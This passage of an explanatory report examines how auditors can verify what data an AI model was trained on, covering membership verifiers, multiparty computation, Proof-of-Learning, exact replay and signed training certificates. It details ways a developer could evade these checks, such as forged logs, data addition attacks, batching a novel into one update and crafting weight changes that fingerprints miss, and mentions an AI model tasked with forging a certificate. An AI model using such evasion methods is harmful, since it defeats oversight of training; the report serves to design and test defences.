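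The evidence is much stronger if an independent host runs the container without internet access and publishes a hash of the finished weights. Customers who have the weights can then check that they came from that run. The auditor should read the code to confirm two things:

- The same entry in the data decides whether a record trains the task and whether the verifier learns to call it a member. The developer then can't mislabel a record without also putting a copy in the external set, and a program can search for copies.
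- Training starts from random weights. A network that someone has already trained may bring undeclared data with it.

Computing the hash adds almost no work, but the host has to supply all the computing power for training and hold the developer's data. That is manageable for a small classifier, but the developer of a large language model would have to move the whole training run to another company's data centre.

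### Multiparty computation

The third suggestion is multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. The developer would train the audited model while the auditor kept control of the verifier.

The usual method splits each number *x* into two shares,

*x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ (mod 2⁶⁴),

where *x*₁ is random, so neither share reveals anything alone. Each party can add its own shares privately, but multiplying two secret numbers requires an exchange of messages. Training a network takes billions of multiplications, which makes for a great deal of traffic.

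According to *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024), a secure protocol guarantees that parties learn only their own outputs and that honest parties get correct results. If the whole joint run used such a protocol, the developer could not tamper with the verifier or secretly add extra records to the task branch. But the developer could still submit false labels, because dishonest parties choose their own inputs, or train the model further after the run.

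Parties can also change their inputs between training and a later audit, as Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Holding Secrets Accountable*. Their system ties both stages to commitments, which stops the developer from swapping the data later but does not show that the original labels were true.

Multiparty training is impractical for all but small models. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) measured multiparty fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Magara, Havemann and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-layer network on medical data. An alternative is homomorphic encryption, which lets one party compute on data it cannot read. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) used it to train a classifier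 of handwritten digits.

| Training run | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, all weights of RoBERTa-large (*SecP-Tuning*) | Multiparty computation | 66 hours and 67 terabytes of traffic |
| Cell measurements from 14 donors, 20 epochs (Magara and colleagues) | Multiparty computation | 20 minutes at 5 gigabits per second, 45 minutes at 1 gigabit |
| 4,800 MNIST digits, ten epochs (Mihara) | Homomorphic encryption | 49 minutes on a graphics processor |

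Mihara's program processed about 16 images a second. At that speed, 50 epochs over the 60,000 training and external images in DeAlcala and colleagues' MNIST experiment would take about 51 hours, and a ResNet50 would presumably take far longer.

*SecP-Tuning* also offers a less demanding method, which took 9 hours and 14 terabytes on the film reviews. It adjusts only a prompt placed before the input and never changes the model's weights, so it would not work for Active MINT, where the verifier's gradients have to change the shared layers.

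Both multiparty studies assume that everyone follows the protocol, but an auditor is needed because the developer might not. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* describes a common protection, which adds a tag to every share to expose cheating and doubles the time each operation takes. *SecP-Tuning* warns that full protection would add much more overhead than its own figures show.

In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) studied the use of finished models and found that the volume of network traffic accounts for most of the cost of multiparty computation. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, 67 terabytes would cost about $3,400. They also warn that it is hard to guarantee the parties won't collude when one provider hosts all the machines. A developer and an auditor are less likely to collude because their interests are opposed, but their machines would usually be far apart and have a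 slower connection than in these experiments.

Split learning would be lighter. The developer would run the shared layers and the task branch and send activations to the auditor, who would run the verifier branch and send back gradients. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divided language models between two parties in a similar way and disguised the activations so that they revealed less about the data. Disguising them added 38% to 40% to training time on a single graphics processor, a test that did not include network delays. Nobody seems to have tried split learning with a membership verifier. The auditor would know that the verifier was genuine, but would still depend on the developer's labels.

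### An acceptance test with 200 records

Whatever safeguards the developer uses, the auditor can test the delivered verifier. Before training, the auditor collects 200 similar records, gives a random 100 of them to the developer as training data and keeps the other 100 private. Afterwards, the auditor runs the verifier on all 200. If it gets 172 right, its accuracy is 86%, with a margin at 95% confidence of

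1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200) = 0.048,

or about 5 points either way.

The two sides should agree on a pass mark beforehand. With a pass mark of 170 out of 200, a verifier whose true accuracy is 80% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 86% would pass about 70% of the time. The auditor should also report results for members and non-members separately. With 100 of each, the margin of error on an 86% result for either group is about 7 points. Even if the verifier flagged none of the 100 non-members, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, so an auditor who needs strong evidence for an accusation should test many more non-members.

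The auditor has to run the verifier independently. If the developer ran it as an online service, the service could look up each record in a list of declared training data and score 100%. The lookup would take less compute than joint training and be more accurate. A verifier is therefore useful for an exclusion claim only if it can detect records that the developer left off the list.

The acceptance test can't show that. The developer knows which 100 records came from the auditor and has every reason to declare them. Even a random sample of all the training data, declared and undeclared, would reveal little. If 1% of the data were undeclared and the verifier treated those records as non-members, the expected number of correct answers on 100 members would fall only from 86 to 85.3.

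A better test would use data that the developer doesn't know is being tracked. A data owner can publish records with random marks, as described earlier, and wait for the developer to collect them. If the marks show that the model trained on those records but the verifier calls them non-members, the auditor has good evidence that either the developer didn't declare them or the verifier is failing. If the verifier misses these records much more often than declared members, that would suggest the developer didn't declare them.

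### Verifiers after fine-tuning

Developers often train a model further after its first release. If this changes the shared layers, the verifier receives activations unlike those it was trained on. Song and Shokri fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifiers on a different set of pictures for 60 epochs and could still detect the chosen records about as well as before. However, their method trains a new discriminator on the model's activations before each test, using artificial records it can regenerate from a secret number. An Active MINT verifier is not retrained in this way, and DeAlcala and colleagues did not test theirs after fine-tuning.

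The verifier also contains no information about the new data. If the developer freezes the shared layers and trains only the task branch, the verifier's output for every picture stays the same, whatever data the developer adds. With the entry placement, most of the network comes after the split, so the model could learn a great deal this way.

An auditor should therefore record a hash of the whole model, including the task branch, and treat the verifier as valid only for that version. Each new version needs its own verifier and acceptance test. These steps don't rule out undeclared training before the first hash, which the certificates in *Training Witnesses* (2026) are meant to do.

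### Who can query the verifier

DeAlcala and colleagues say an advantage of Active MINT is that the developer does not have to disclose training data or give access to the model. This is true when the verifier is being set up, since the auditor needs no labelled sample. But if the public can query a working verifier, every answer discloses something about the training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that showing someone's record is in data from an addiction treatment programme can itself violate their privacy.

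Song and Shokri describe their joint training partly as an attack of this kind. When they blanked out the central 8 × 8 pixels of 32 × 32 pictures, their discriminator still found 67% of the chosen records, with a precision of 0.88. Someone who knows only part of a record could therefore try different versions of the missing part and keep the one with the highest score.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that people can usually deny being in the data, because others may share the details that an attacker knows. This is convincing for a table of ages and postcodes but less so for a photograph of a face. The verifier's errors also leave some room for denial. In the earlier example, where one record in a hundred was a member, a single flag was right only about 6% of the time. But if the verifier's errors are independent, each further flag multiplies the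 odds by about 6, so three flagged photographs of the same person raise the probability that the person is in the data to about 70%.

The developer also has secrets to protect. *idSCD* (2026), which presents another method for identifying training datasets, warns that such methods can reveal commercially sensitive information. A competitor could run a few hundred pictures from a commercial archive through a public verifier to find out whether the developer had licensed the archive. Multiparty training would not prevent this, because it hides the data during the computation but not what the finished model's outputs reveal, as Magara and colleagues note.

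Having an auditor or a public authority hold the verifier reduces these risks. The auditor could ask claimants to show that they own the record or appear in it, and limit the number of queries. The developer would then disclose little to outsiders, but unless the auditor accepts its labels on trust, it would still have to open its training records to the auditor or let a trusted host run the training.

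## Checking the developer's record of a training run

If the auditor has to see the training records anyway, checking them directly may be simpler than using a verifier. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in the order used for training, the code and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run). If the transcript is genuine, the auditor can test an inclusion, exclusion or completeness claim by searching the data. But it is hard to tell whether the transcript is genuine, since a developer that trained on pirated novels may leave them out.

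### Proof-of-Learning

The method began as a way to settle who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it. During training, the owner saves the weights every *k* steps and logs which records went into each step, along with a hash of those records. An auditor can later load a checkpoint, repeat the next *k* steps on the logged records, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid if every entry satisfies

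*d*(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ ε.

Here θᵢ stands for the logged weights, *x*ᵢ for the data that came next, *g* for the training procedure, *d* for a distance between two sets of weights, and ε for a tolerance.

The auditor needs the tolerance because graphics processors round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order, so two honest runs end up with different weights. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, then tried to reproduce the run from the same starting weights with the same batches. The error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models when they repeated one step at a time, and 96% when they repeated the whole run. An auditor therefore has to check short stretches of training, each starting from a saved checkpoint, rather than retrain the model and compare the final weights.

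To save computing time, the auditor repeats only the largest weight changes in each epoch, where a forger's shortcuts should be easiest to see. Jia and colleagues argued, incorrectly, that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts the method to scientific work, cites later research in which forged logs passed the check with less computation. The original research group also published a critique, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

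A training log that is expensive to forge would not be enough for a data audit. The expense may deter someone who stole a model to avoid the cost of training, but a developer hiding its use of pirated novels has already paid for training and may be willing to pay for a forged log too. In 2022, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri showed on small networks that forged logs can support false claims about the training set.

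### Uniqueness and faithfulness

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The auditor should catch any forgery that is computationally feasible, however much the developer spends on it. This requires two conditions:

- **Uniqueness:** the developer cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights through an honest run.
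- **Faithfulness:** if the checkpoints did not come from training on the declared data, the auditor can detect it.

A developer could break uniqueness by claiming that weights very close to the finished model's were its random starting point, then training for a few steps on harmless data. The transcript would be useless even though every step in it was real. A developer could break faithfulness by inventing the checkpoints.

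Choi and colleagues propose a set of heuristic checks but do not prove that the set is secure. The auditor runs the checks that need little compute on every segment (the stretch of training between two checkpoints) and retrains only a few segments, because retraining needs much more compute.

### A seed made from the data

The known attacks on uniqueness depend on the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the batches. In one attack, the developer picks convenient starting weights. Jia and colleagues had proposed a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random, but it is loose enough for an attacker to pass with deliberately chosen weights. In another attack, the developer designs or reorders batches so that each update pushes the weights towards a target.

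Choi and colleagues remove both choices by deriving the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*).

*H* is a cryptographic hash, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the records, ∘ joins strings together, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so that it can train on the same data more than once. Public random number generators turn *s* into the starting weights and the order of the records. The developer holds out the last records in that order as the validation set.

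Changing one letter in one novel changes the novel's hash, and with it the seed, the starting weights and the order of all the data. The developer can't design a record to push the weights in a particular direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that record. It also can't delete a novel from the declared data after training, because the remaining records would produce a different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

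The validation set also supplies non-members that resemble the members, which an auditor of a finished model usually lacks.

A developer that plans the lie in advance can get around the seed by computing it from the data it intends to declare and then secretly adding the novel to the run. Choi and colleagues call this a data addition attack, and it is the hardest attack for their method to detect.

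### The memorization test

A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this for a record *d* and weights *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on the validation set − loss on *d*,

and then take the change over one segment:

Δ(*d*, *i*) = *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) − *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose that at checkpoint 6 the average validation loss is 3.25 and the loss on a certain page is 3.24, so *M* is 0.01. At checkpoint 7 the losses are 3.20 and 3.10, so *M* is 0.10 and Δ is 0.09. The model improved more on this page than on the validation data, which suggests that the page was in segment 7.

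A single record is weak evidence, so the auditor samples many. To check the order of the data, the auditor finds the median Δ over the whole training set and counts how many of the records sampled from the segment exceed it. If the declared order is false, about half should exceed it. With 100 sampled records, 65 or more would exceed the median by chance about 0.2% of the time. The auditor can pool these counts over all checkpoints, so each segment needs only a small sample. The test shows which segment a record was in but not where in the segment it was, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

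The same quantity limits how much of a segment the developer can have skipped. The auditor picks a low level of Δ, such as the one that 10% of validation records fall below. Skipped records should behave like validation records, since the model trained on neither, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, then

share of the segment below the level ≥ κ × share of the validation set below the level.

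If 3% of the segment's records fall below the level, κ is at most 3%/10%, so the developer skipped at most 30% of the segment. The developer may have skipped none, because a few records that the model trained on can also fall below the level.

With 4,800 sampled records, sampling error could put the 3% off by half a percentage point either way, which would move the 30% limit to between 25% and 35%. The estimate also assumes that the skipped records are typical. If the developer skipped only near-copies of records it kept, the model would improve on the copies too, and the auditor would underestimate how much was missing.

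### Weight changes and retraining

Neither use of the memorization test can reveal undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't have those records and can't compute a loss on them. Instead, the auditor measures the distance between successive checkpoints, ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖. Extra data usually means extra updates, so this distance should be unusually large for a segment that included undeclared data. The auditor marks a segment for retraining if its distance is an outlier compared with those of neighbouring segments.

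To retrain a segment, the auditor starts from *W*ᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared records in the declared order, and obtains weights *V*. The error is

‖*V* − *W*ᵢ‖ / average of ‖*V* − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖,

that is, the gap between the two results relative to how far the weights moved. An error above the tolerance is strong evidence against the transcript, and the auditor can retrain the segment several more times to see how much honest results vary.

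The auditor should also retrain some segments at random. A developer that adds data to every segment makes all the distances larger, and then none of them stands out. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the probability of choosing at least one false segment. If *k* of *N* segments are false and the auditor retrains *s* of them, it is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. With 18 segments, 9 of them false, there are 816 ways to choose three segments and 84 ways to choose three honest ones. Retraining three at random therefore exposes the fraud about 90% of the time. If only one segment is false, the probability is 3/18, or about 17%, and the auditor would have to retrain 17 of the 18 to raise it to 90%.

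These odds hold only if retraining always exposes a false segment and the developer can't guess which segments the auditor will pick. The developer should therefore commit to the whole transcript before the auditor draws the sample.

### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, a little less than one epoch. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each, and then simulated four kinds of fraud.

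| What the developer did (Choi and colleagues) | Memorization test | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | Memory of earlier segments stops abruptly at the join | Large jump at the join |
| Filled the gap between two real checkpoints with averages of them | No sign of training on the declared data | Jump broken into small steps |
| Added 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one segment | Nothing unusual | Spike at that segment |
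| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Detected, even at 5% | Not the main test |

Retraining also distinguished segments with added data from honest ones. The memorization test is useful against interpolated checkpoints because the attacker could choose the averages so that the validation loss exactly followed the curve of an honest run. A sample of 1% of the data was enough to detect them.

The researchers also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The memorization effect was clearer in the larger models. In the 70-million-parameter model, it faded towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low and each record changes the weights less. The limit on skipped data was then too loose to be useful. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the effect remained clear to the end. Even with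 5,000 steps between checkpoints, the limit for an honest segment was about 5%, so a developer could save checkpoints less often and still use this test. All the models are small by current standards, but the clearer effect in the larger ones is encouraging.

The new tests take about 1.3% of the original training compute. The auditor computes losses for four samples, each 1% of the data: the segment's own records at two checkpoints, validation records, and training records from the whole run. Computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1%/3. Retraining three of 18 segments would add another 17%, which is affordable for a model like GPT-2 but probably not for one that cost hundreds of millions to train.

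### Why one novel escapes

A novel of 130,000 tokens is about 0.03% of one GPT-2 segment. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested on that model was 5% of a segment, which is about 25 million tokens, or 190 novels. On the smallest Pythia model, they tested an addition as small as 1/32 of a segment, about 3%, and retraining still revealed it. Retraining can't be expected to reveal an addition a hundred times smaller, because its effect on the weights may be no larger than the differences between honest runs.

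Even if retraining could detect a single novel, the auditor would have to pick the one segment that contains it. The novel would hardly change the distance between the checkpoints, so the auditor would have to rely on the random draw, which has a 17% chance of picking that segment. A developer can also hide a larger addition by skipping the same amount of declared data, which keeps the number of updates normal. The limit on skipped data may reveal the swap, but only if the amount is large enough.

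Choi and colleagues say that their method does not handle small additions and cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden triggers trained into a model). *Training Witnesses* likewise reports low detection rates for added data in its comparison with their statistical test. For the novelist, a transcript that passes every check is therefore very weak evidence that the developer left her book out. A transcript that lists her book would help her a great deal, since the developer has no reason to invent that entry.

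Larger collections might also escape detection. The roughly 480,000 works on the list in the Anthropic settlement would come to about 62 billion tokens if each were as long as this novel. Spread evenly over a run of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.6% of every segment, well below any share tested in these experiments. Any segment chosen at random would have a false record, but whether retraining could expose it would depend on how much honest runs vary on the hardware.

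### What the developer has to disclose

The auditor needs all the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and random seeds, every checkpoint, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run. This is close to everything the developer has. But the developer doesn't have to change how it trains, except to fix the seeds and data order and keep the records.

Choi and colleagues describe checkpoints as copies of the weights. An auditor should also ask for the state of the optimizer, the learning rate schedule, the random number generator and the position in the data, because a replay depends on these too, as Xia and colleagues point out. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, and saving them triples the size of a checkpoint. At four bytes per number, a full checkpoint takes 1.5 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 1.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion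 parameters.

There are ways to expose less. In a variant that Jia and colleagues call lazy verification, the developer publishes only hashes of the data and reveals records when the auditor asks for them. If the auditor checks a share *c* of the steps in each of *E* epochs, the expected share of the dataset that the developer has to reveal is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*E*.

Checking a tenth of the training steps reveals 10% of the data if the model trained for one epoch, 65% if it trained for ten, and practically all of it if it trained for 200. Lazy verification therefore suits language models much better than image classifiers, because language models train on most texts only once or a few times.

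Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a stronger protection. The developer first reports hashes, then later brings the data, weights and settings to a computing cluster that both sides trust. The checks run there, and the auditor receives the results. Choi and colleagues recommend disconnecting such a cluster from outside networks. This arrangement would suit a government authority.

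Hardware may be the largest obstacle for an independent auditor. The auditor needs machines that can rerun a segment of the model's training, though they don't have to reproduce the developer's results bit for bit. As future work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together. The auditor could repeat this request until the segments are small enough to check independently.

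### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A company that adapts an existing model starts from someone else's weights, so it can't derive them from a seed. Jia and colleagues therefore require a log for the earlier model and any model before it. If the general-purpose model behind the tool that ranks job applicants has no log, the authority can check only the training the company did afterwards. A commitment to the original weights would at least show where that training began.

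Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap because the model trains on its own answers. The developer would have to know those answers in advance to compute the seed. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, along with continuous online learning and methods that train several models together. If new data arrive in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch, but this doesn't help when the data depend on the current weights.

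A developer could still commit to the problems it uses in reinforcement learning and log the model's answers. An auditor who can reproduce the run exactly could then generate the answers again and compare them with the log. Without exact reproduction, small rounding differences can change a word early in an answer and everything after it.

### Exact replay

Small additions are hard to detect mainly because the auditor has to tolerate some difference between the replay and the original. If an honest replay matched the original bit for bit, the auditor could set the tolerance to zero and detect even one extra novel in any segment that contained it.

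Replays of a training run differ because computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different processors group long sums differently, so their results differ in the last digits, and thousands of steps amplify the difference. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a remedy in which the developer logs its rounding decisions and the auditor follows them. This gave identical results on three types of graphics processor for an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model. If the developer and auditor get different results, they can find the first step that differs by repeatedly halving the part of the run that contains it, which takes about 15 comparisons for 18,000 steps.

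Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) applied exact replay to a complete pretraining run in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using software that adds numbers in the same order on every kind of processor. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on ordinary hardware and compare the resulting hash with the published one.

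The run had roughly 85,000 steps, too many for one person to check. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, would need about 15 minutes per step. They propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. The volunteers should divide the steps among themselves rather than choose them at random. With 85,000 random choices, they would still have about a 37% chance of missing any given step, and a developer could hide the text of a novel in a single step.

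Auditors can rule out undeclared data if they check every step from the random starting weights to the released model. This is the strongest support a transcript can give for a completeness claim, but it takes much more computing time. Training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software on the six machines that Gensyn used, and nearly seven times slower on one. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and scores lower on standard tests. The developer must also be willing to publish its data, which rules out most commercial models.

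When the data must stay private, an auditor can combine exact replay with sampling. Xia and colleagues designed *ReplayAudit* for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to its records before the auditor draws a sample of steps to check. Using identical settings, the researchers reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But sampling can still miss a false step. If one of 200 steps is false and the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of picking the false one is 5%.

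Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking steps with unusual losses or weight changes more often. In two experiments with altered learning rates, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67%. When the company skipped updates instead, the false steps looked ordinary, and the audit took 38% longer than one with random selection. The researchers also set the sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not know. A step with one extra novel would probably look ordinary too, so targeting would probably help the auditor little.

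If the auditor's hardware differs from the developer's and neither side controls the rounding, the auditor must allow some tolerance when comparing results. *OVIG* (2026) treats the length of the replayed interval as a trade-off between storage and precision. Shorter intervals require more stored checkpoints, but honest results have less time to drift apart, so the auditor can set a tighter tolerance. This limits how much a cheating developer can change without being detected.

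Storage and replay still take substantial resources on both sides. *Training Witnesses* makes this its main criticism of a recent checkpoint-and-replay method by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning* (2026). *SciCheck* reduces the storage by having the scientist commit to all of an epoch's checkpoints with a single hash. After the draw, the scientist needs to keep only the selected segments, and so never has to store all the checkpoints from more than one epoch at once.

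## Certificates produced while the model trains

A developer can avoid storing thousands of checkpoints by having a program check the updates during training, while the weights and data are still in memory. The auditor then gets a certificate, a signed record of those checks, and doesn't have to repeat the training or hold the data. In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma describe such a system and test it on language models with up to 2 billion parameters.

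### A signed record of every update

Each update changes the weights θ and the optimizer state *s* (for AdamW, its running averages). The developer commits to an update program *f* beforehand, and every honest update satisfies

(θᵢ₊₁, *s*ᵢ₊₁) = *f*(θᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the declared batch. A recording program runs alongside training and does the following at each update:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update.
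2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state afterwards.
3. It hashes these fingerprints together with the previous record and a number unique to the run, and turns the result into a random draw between 0 and 1.
4. If the draw is at most 0.01, it runs *f* again on the same inputs and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, with a key that it uses only once.

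The developer can't know whether the program will replay an update until that update's fingerprints are recorded. Changing a record later would alter its hash and break the link to the next record.

The auditor checks the signatures, the links, the draws and the replay results, and confirms that the weights after each update match the weights before the next one. One processor core is enough for these checks. The auditor also computes the fingerprint of the released model and looks for it in the record.

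### The odds of catching a false update

An update is false if it did not come from running the declared program on the declared batch. The replay uses the developer's own processors and the same compiled program, so an honest result should match exactly, and even one undeclared sequence in a batch should show. If every replay of a false update exposes it, replaying a share *c* of updates catches at least one of *k* false ones with probability

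1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*.

| Number of false updates | Chance of catching at least one with 1% replayed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

A novel of 130,000 tokens fills 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the developer shuffles them into 64 different updates, the chance of detection is 47%, but it falls to 1% if the whole novel goes into one large batch, which a developer who wants to hide the book can arrange. To catch a single false update 95% of the time, a verifier would have to replay 95% of the run, nearly doubling the computation.

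The method is much more likely to detect large collections. If pirated books made up 0.6% of every batch, every update would be false and detection would be practically certain.

These odds assume that the developer gets only one attempt. If it could retry freely, it could abandon any run in which a replay exposed it and start again. The auditor therefore registers each run's unique number in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Long training runs often crash for innocent reasons, so the developer and auditor also need a rule for resuming from the last signed record.

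### What the weight fingerprint adds

Without a fingerprint of the weights, the developer could record each update accurately but swap in different weights between updates. Hashing every weight at every update would reveal the swap but slow training. The recording program instead multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix *Q*, which a graphics processor can do quickly, and hashes the much smaller result.

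If a row of weights is (1, 2, 3, 4) and *Q* has one column whose entries are all 0.5, the product is 5. Changing any single weight changes the product, so a hidden change must alter at least two, for example by adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. With *l* random columns, a hidden change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in every row it touches.

The developer can read *Q* from the record and design a change that *Q* doesn't reveal. Each replay therefore also compares the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Training on an extra record normally alters the optimizer state, so a replay would expose it. But suppose the developer makes an honest update and then adds a hidden change to 10% of the weights. A replay has only a one in ten chance of checking a changed weight, so the chance of detection falls from 1% to 0.1% per update, and 300 such updates would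 all go undetected 74% of the time. The 95% figure applies to ordinary training on undeclared data, and the formal guarantee for the worst case is far weaker.

Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this on a model with 100 million parameters. Starting from honestly trained weights, they altered the model's predictions on chosen text while trying to keep the fingerprint the same. The fingerprint detected every attempt they report, but an outside attacker may find a better method.

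### Looking up a text in the record

To make texts searchable, the recording program hashes every run of *L* consecutive tokens in each batch. For tokens *t*₁ to *t*_L, the hash is

*t*₁*a*^(*L*−1) + *t*₂*a*^(*L*−2) + … + *t*_L (mod *p*),

where *a* is a fixed number and *p* a large prime. With *a* = 10 and windows of two tokens, the sequence 5, 2, 7 gives 52 and 27.

The system's example code uses windows of 32 tokens. A novelist's auditor would tokenize the book, hash all 129,969 windows and search for them. A match shows that a declared batch contained that passage. If nothing matches, no declared batch contained 32 consecutive tokens of the novel. This lookup is exact, but claiming that the novel was excluded from training also requires that the developer used only the declared batches, and the evidence for that is only as strong as the replay odds.

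The hashes could also expose the data. If the record lists them in order, as the published formula suggests, anyone who knows the first window can calculate every later token. In the example, someone who knows that the text begins 5, 2 can compute the next token as 27 − 10 × 52 + 100 × 5 = 7. A developer with private data should apply a secure hash to each value before releasing it. Even then, someone who knows 31 tokens of a passage could guess the next one by trying every token in the vocabulary (about 100,000 in these experiments).

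### Tests and overhead

Liu and Sharma simulated a developer who replaced declared sequences, added undeclared ones or left some out, spreading the changes evenly over the run. When 1% of updates were replayed, detection rates closely matched the calculated odds. Detection was nearly certain for any amount of data that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, meaning to plant harmful behaviour in it.

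The statistical test in Proof-of-Training-Data did not reliably detect added sequences. But the comparison with this older method is somewhat unfair, because it seems to leave out the method's weight-change and retraining checks.

For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two H100 graphics processors, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Some of the recording happens while the processors are exchanging data, so it adds less to the training time. The tests covered 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a normal pretraining run, and didn't include the thousands of processors that a frontier model needs.

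### Trusting a program on the developer's machine

The developer controls the machine that runs the recording program, so the mathematical proof of security relies on a secure attestation method, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a given program correctly. The overhead figures come from the fast version, which relies instead on obfuscated code to hide the signing keys. This version is secure only if the developer can't extract the keys or alter the code. The paper gives no overhead figures for the zkVM version.

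Obfuscation has a poor record. The paper cites a 2002 design for hiding a common cipher's key in software, which cryptographers broke about two years later. The recording program also shares a Python interpreter with the developer's own code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against tampering there as best-effort.

In a small test, the AI model Kimi K3 had eight hours to produce a false certificate that would pass, and it failed. This is little evidence of what a developer could do with months to try and a lawsuit at stake. The obfuscated version seems adequate for research papers and leaderboards, where it makes cheating harder. For a legal dispute, the auditor should ask for an independent host to run the recording program.

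### Open data and open weights

What a certificate can show depends on what the developer releases.

| Released by the developer | What the certificate can show (*Training Witnesses*) |
|---|---|
| Data, training program and weights | Which data the developer used, and that a given text was not among them |
| Weights only | That a given text, such as a benchmark question, was not in the training data |
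| Access through an API | Neither |

If access is limited to the weights, the developer can keep the update program secret and use it to hide training data. Suppose the developer adds 1 to every token number in the novel before recording the batch, and the update program subtracts 1 before training. The lookup finds nothing and every replay succeeds, although the model trained on the whole book.

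The update program could also contain the data itself. The system measures the program's size to prevent this, but the paper sets no numerical limit, and a compressed novel takes up only about 200 kilobytes. An auditor who relies on an exclusion result should therefore read the program, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

The certificate doesn't cover the starting weights either, but the auditor has access to them and can check whether they were random. As with a training transcript, a certificate for fine-tuning doesn't cover the data used to train the original model.

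### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an auditor that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which the developer commits to a dataset and proves that the training algorithm, starting from a random seed, produced the final model. The proof covers every update, and the auditor doesn't have to trust obfuscated code or a chip maker.

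Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. To check that a matrix *C* equals *AB*, an auditor can pick a random vector *r* and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute *AB*. A wrong *C* is very unlikely to pass if the entries of *r* come from a large range. Proof systems use related shortcuts on committed numbers, so the auditor never sees the matrices.

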